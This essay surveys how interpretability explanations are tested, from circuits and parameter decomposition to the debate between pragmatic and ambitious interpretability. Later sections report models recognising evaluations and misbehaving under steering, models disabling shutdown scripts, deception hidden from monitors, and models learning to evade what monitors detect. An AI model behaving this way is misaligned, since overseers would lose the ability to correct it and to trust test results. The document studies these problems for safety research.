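Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on short stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and these looked easy to interpret. Drori then searched for a circuit that does a nonsensical task. After a sentence beginning "when rita went to the woods", the circuit had to continue with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The search found a circuit with about 30 nodes that did this more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing correctly between "he" and "she". So a small circuit that does a task well may exist even if the model never does that task.

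Some nodes also changed roles once the rest of the model was removed. In one case, a node that responded to male names in the full model responded to female names in the circuit. In another, the full model found the name by attending to it, while the circuit attended equally to every word and relied on a signal that was strong only on names.

A simplified IOI task shows how this can mislead. After "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the correct next word is "him". In the prompts Drori used for the automated search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second person. Many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that did this. These circuits failed whenever the two people had the same gender, while the model itself was right on 81% of those prompts.

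Drori set the activity of nodes left out of the circuit to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. He thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, so his results don't show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong. Gao and colleagues say full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. Drori's results are still a good reason not to treat a smaller circuit as a better explanation.

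Replying to Drori, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition described a likely cause. When a search can remove many nodes, it can choose a set whose effects cancel. If one node adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, even though both are active in the model. The researcher suggested letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly unimportant nodes to remove. The adversary would remove only one of the two, which would change the logit and expose the error.

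### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights, not its activity, into parts. Each table of weights $W$ becomes a sum of simple components:

$$W = \sum_c W_c$$

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three aims for the components. They should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. The first aim avoids one problem with replacement models, since the components together are the original network. But it doesn't guarantee a good division, because many different sets of components can add up to the same weights, just as 10 is both 7 + 3 and 6 + 4.

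*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that the first version of the method needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings, and introduces a version that needs less compute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) used the third version, which builds in the adversary, to decompose a small language model, including its attention layers, which have been difficult to decompose with transcoders and sparse autoencoders. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, edited the same model, which it reports has 67 million parameters. Training only the one component whose description mentioned nothing but German worked better than training a broader selection, which is modest evidence that the component's function matches its description.

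The decomposition in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* marks some components as unimportant on each input, and removing any combination of them should leave the output nearly unchanged. The paper tests this with an adversarial search that improves the choice of what to remove, one step at a time. It finds that the decomposition is somewhat robust to about 20 steps and not at all robust to 160 or more, so on the strictest reading, the claim that these components don't matter is false.

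That reading may be too strict. A model has many tiny effects that normally average out, and an adversary can combine them so that even a correct explanation fails the test. The researchers limit this by making the adversary use one pattern of removals for a whole batch of texts. It is still an open question how robust a faithful decomposition should be. The researchers consider the method more or less ready for larger models.

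### Random networks and rival explanations

Some tests check whether a finding depends on the network having been trained. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a statistical test to compare the trained network with randomised ones. Suppose a method scores 0.90 on a trained network, and someone then runs it on 99 randomised copies. If none of the copies reaches 0.90, a score that high would occur by chance only about 1 time in 100. If none reaches 0.90 but they typically score 0.85, the result is still statistically significant, but training accounts for only 0.05 of the score.

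The paper ran such a test on probes, which are simple classifiers used to predict a property from a model's activity. Some apparent discoveries disappeared, and the remaining effects were considerably smaller.

Besides randomising all the weights, researchers can reset a single block of layers to see whether the finding depends on what that block learned, or examine a half-trained copy to see when the finding first appeared. They can also compare an explanation with specific rivals, using inputs for which the explanations predict different results.

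*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the random comparison a low bar. The paper lists four reasons why a finding can mislead:

- It varies with the data sample or the random seed.
- Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- The researchers measured something other than what they claim.

Ordinary statistics deals with the first, and comparison with random networks helps a lot with the last. Neither helps when several explanations fit equally well, as with the 159 perfect placements in the XOR network, which could all easily beat a random network.

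### Circuits that survive a change of examples

The first of those four problems is serious for circuits, because a search may find a different circuit if the researcher changes a few prompts. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a guarantee against this in *Certified Circuits*. They delete each example with probability $p$, run the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times with different deletions. They include a component in the circuit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and exclude it if it is absent from more than that share. They also leave out components that meet neither condition, which they consider unstable.

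The guarantee covers up to $r$ examples added, removed or replaced, where $r$ is the largest whole number no greater than

$$\frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}$$

Replacing one example does not affect the runs that had deleted it. In the main image experiments, $p$ was 0.6 and $\tau$ was 0.95. At most 40% of the runs can then change their result, so a component that appeared in 95% of them will still appear in at least 55%. With two replacements, up to 64% of runs could change and the component might no longer appear in a majority, so $r$ is 1.

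Anani and colleagues describe the circuit as provably unchanged, but their reasoning guarantees only that the majority stays the same. A component that falls from 95% to 55% would count as undecided if someone repeated the analysis with the same threshold. A guarantee for one example is also fairly weak, although they report settings that cover as many as 59 examples.

Leaving out unstable components made the circuits smaller. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit had 58% fewer connections than the best ordinary one and was equally accurate. Because the runs can share most of their calculations, the procedure took only about 2.4 times as long as a single search.

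A stable explanation can still be unfaithful to the model. If every example has 0 as its second digit, a search will return the explanation that the adding network copies the first digit, however many examples are removed. A clearer case comes from Anani and colleagues, who tested circuits from an image classifier, ResNet-101, on a set of difficult photographs. The certified circuits recognised 94% of them, while the full model recognised 7%. Anani and colleagues present this as a sign that the circuits capture the right concepts, but each circuit had to recognise only pictures of its own class, which it could do by favouring that class for every picture. Circuits this accurate can't explain why the full model failed on most of the photographs.

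### What each test can refute

| Test | What it can refute | What it can miss | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing | Claims that a part, or a difference between inputs, doesn't matter | Errors that cancel, vague claims, cases absent from the data | GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) |
| Estimating as well as sampling | Explanations that imply the wrong average behaviour | Wrong explanations whose estimates happen to be right | 32 parameters, among trained networks |
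| Networks with a known mechanism | Claims that a method reliably finds mechanisms | Problems that arise only in ordinary models | Small transformers built for the purpose |
| Isolating a circuit in a weight-sparse model | Claims that the circuit is enough for the task | Parts that change their role in isolation | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Adversarial removal of weight components | Claims that the other components don't matter | Combinations that the adversary doesn't find | 67 million parameters |
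| Comparison with random networks | Claims that a finding reflects training | Wrong accounts of what the network learned | At least 410 million parameters |
| Stability certificate | Claims that a circuit doesn't depend on a few examples | Circuits that are stable but wrong | GPT-2 small |

The sizes in the last column measure different things. The 32 parameters are an entire network, and ARC's explanation of it has to account for all of them. The results for GPT-2 small concern single tasks such as IOI, each a tiny part of what the model can do.

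## When is a partial explanation enough?

Developers already release models far larger than any these tests have covered, so they have to act on incomplete explanations. Researchers disagree about whether to focus on making partial findings useful or keep working towards a full account of the mechanism.

### The pragmatic position

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they found the progress of such work, including their own, disappointing. They now judge research by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a longer-term safety goal. In one, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and others try to discover it.

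The team adopted this standard after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It had tried to reconstruct models' activity more accurately with fewer active features, and the scores improved, but nobody could say what score would make the method useful. The team learned more when it tried to use the features on actual tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built from a few features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda concludes that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but that simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

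Nanda, Engels and colleagues still consider full reverse-engineering a reasonable bet for part of the field. They think networks have some readable structure behind their main behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance, and they are willing to leave the tail unexplained. The drawback is that the tail would probably include the heads missing from the IOI circuit, and those heads helped to explain many of GPT-2 small's errors.

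Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding how models work, and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output may reveal less. Another is that models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real systems. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

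### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave well because it recognised the tests?

The DeepMind team's main example is an investigation by Lindsey's team. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model never misbehaved, but in over 80% of the scenarios it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

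Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), its safety report on the model, explains that models rarely misbehave when they say they are in a test, so the good result might not carry over to real use. Excluding the cases where the model mentioned a test wouldn't solve the problem, because it might recognise other tests without saying so.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and looked for features that became more active on the scenarios during the later stages of training. The feature with the largest increase had the label "fake or suspicious content". They measured it on the text of the scenarios alone, so the increase didn't just reflect the model's own remarks about being tested.

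They then used steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activity or subtracting it while the model runs. They chose ten features and four differences between pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Subtracting any of these 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Its behaviour changed less consistently:

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, without steering | Misbehaved, without steering | Misbehaved, with the most effective steering | Misbehaved, Claude Sonnet 4 |
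|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 general temptations | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 on sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

To check whether any strong disturbance would make a model misbehave, the researchers subtracted ten random features, none of which caused misbehaviour in the general scenarios. This is good evidence that the chosen features did more than disturb the model, because the random ones had the same strength. The evidence is weaker for the differences between prompts, which had other strengths, and Nanda, Engels and colleagues report that one of these differences worked best.

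A direction could also represent both recognising a test and behaving ethically, so subtracting it would weaken both. Anthropic couldn't rule this out but thought it unlikely, because the pairs of prompts didn't mention good or bad behaviour.

The researchers examined 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model to see whether the features mattered without steering. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly.

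Anthropic concluded that the model's improvement over earlier models came partly from recognising when it was being tested. It did not claim to know the mechanism, and suggested that recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles. None of the features that grew during training were for deception or secrecy, but Anthropic said this did not rule out deception. It also said that even perfectly understanding how the model behaves in contrived tests would not be enough to give confidence about real use.

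Nanda, Engels and colleagues summarise the case more boldly, writing that the tests had measured evaluation awareness instead of alignment, and that steering revealed misalignment "at a rate of roughly 8%". They acknowledge that the tests were contrived. But the 8% comes from the most effective steering on one set of scenarios, and steering had no effect on the financial crimes. Neither the 8% nor the original 0% is the model's true rate of misbehaviour.

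The finding was still useful because it showed that the test results probably looked too good, and Anthropic took it as a reason to build more realistic tests. In its later assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

### The ambitious position

A few days after the DeepMind announcement, Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers, defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) presents his own views, not OpenAI's. His best argument is that people who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. He compares them to someone who repairs software by changing settings until it runs. The steering experiments fit this description.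 Steering changed behaviour in two sets of scenarios but not in the third, and because nobody knows why, nobody can predict what it would do in a fourth.

Gao adds that some hypotheses about a model are hard to tell apart by observing its behavior. A model that shares its developers' aims and one that only pretends to could behave identically in every test. If so, the difference would have to be in their internal mechanisms.

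Gao believes that the field can measure its progress, although every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise. He sees this as room for improvement and points out that circuits in weight-sparse models are far simpler than the IOI circuit. A sceptic could instead take the zeros as a sign that the goal is out of reach, and Gao concedes that it might be.

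A commenter under his post gave the strongest reply. Nobody can keep all the details of a large model in mind, so a person would have to answer one question about it at a time. But to be certain of even one answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires understanding the whole model. They could settle for strong evidence instead, but self-repair makes that hard to get too, and it is unclear how this goal would differ from the pragmatic one.

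This is a convincing objection to certainty, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that a method is more likely to keep working if people understand it better. The commenter agrees that many ambitious projects may carry over better to future systems, so the disagreement is partly about how to divide the field's effort.

The debate is also about how to evaluate interpretability work. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if interpretability has to beat methods that take less effort on practical tasks, the field will keep work that scores well rather than work that produces understanding. That could happen, but Nanda, Engels and colleagues also accept a successful prediction as a proxy task, and predictions can test explanations of mechanisms as well as tools.

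### Detecting a pattern and changing a behaviour

A monitor that looks for a known pattern, such as requests for help with a weapon, needs measured error rates rather than an account of the mechanism. The rates should come from realistic examples, including harmless ones that look similar. The pattern's frequency also matters. If it occurs in one conversation in 10,000, and a monitor catches 95% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only about one alarm in 106 will be correct.

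A wrong account of the whole model does little harm here as long as people keep measuring the errors, but it becomes dangerous when they rely on the account instead. Nanda, Engels and colleagues imagine a lie detector that picks up only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception, so an operator who believed it had found the model's "lying mechanism" would trust it too much. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Another commenter under Gao's post notes that relying on such signals can create an incentive for models to hide what the monitors detect.

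Someone who wants to steer a model on familiar kinds of input needs to show that the behaviour changes as intended, that random directions of equal strength don't have the same effect, and that other abilities survive. It doesn't matter much if they are wrong about what the direction represents. Similarly, ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that may never have stored it. A wrong interpretation would matter if they used the intervention to explain the model's normal behaviour, or expected it to work on very different inputs.

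### Suggesting a hypothesis

A hypothesis needs the least evidence, because researchers use it to decide what to test. In a project that the DeepMind team supervised, researchers studying made-up answers found features that seemed to be active only on names the model had information about. They suspected that the model represents whether a name is familiar. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to a simple question.

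If the researchers had been wrong, they would have lost some time on the experiment. A wrong global account does more damage at this stage if it stops people from considering other hypotheses, or if it seems so plausible that they never test it.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Predictions need stronger evidence, because people use them where they have no results yet. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down while it was solving maths problems, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and comply, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. The researchers predicted that it would comply if the prompt said clearly that the shutdown took priority, and it complied every time.

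This was a good test, since a model determined to avoid shutdown might well have ignored the clearer instruction. The explanation was partial and used nothing from inside the model, but it was enough to predict the effect of a new prompt. However, the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same instruction. A developer who assumed that models in general resist shutdown only when confused would have been wrong about those models.

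A mathematician who commented on Gao's post asked whether separate explanations might together cover all the relevant inputs, even if no single one does. That could be enough for prediction, but only if someone can tell which explanation applies to a new input. With the BERT neuron that had three labels, for example, a user would need to know which collection a sentence resembled, and to notice when it resembled none of them.

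### Ruling out a hidden cause

Showing that something is absent, such as a hidden goal, is the most demanding use of an explanation. Nanda expects interpretability to help demonstrate misalignment, but says "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). Behavioural tests have a similar limit. If a model never misbehaves in 100 randomly chosen scenarios, its true rate of misbehaviour in scenarios of that kind could still be as high as 3% (with 95% confidence), and the result doesn't cover other kinds.

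An unsuccessful search is informative only if the method usually finds what it is meant to find. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If the search finds 90% of such goals and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If it finds 30%, the chance falls only to about 7%. Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting goals in other models, but the estimate will be too high if goals that arise on their own are harder to find.

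Developers therefore combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment throughout its models' behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It cites experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how the current models were trained, and its alignment assessment. This is better than relying on one method, but the combined evidence is weaker than it looks if one problem can affect several parts of it. For example, Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That could make the results for both current and earlier models look too good.

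A wrong global account does the most harm when it claims that a danger is absent, because people who believe it, including regulators who accept it in a technical file, have less reason to keep looking for the danger. Gao's case for understanding the whole mechanism is also strongest for such claims, and the commenter's reply matters most, because the evidence has to cover the parts of the model that nobody has examined.
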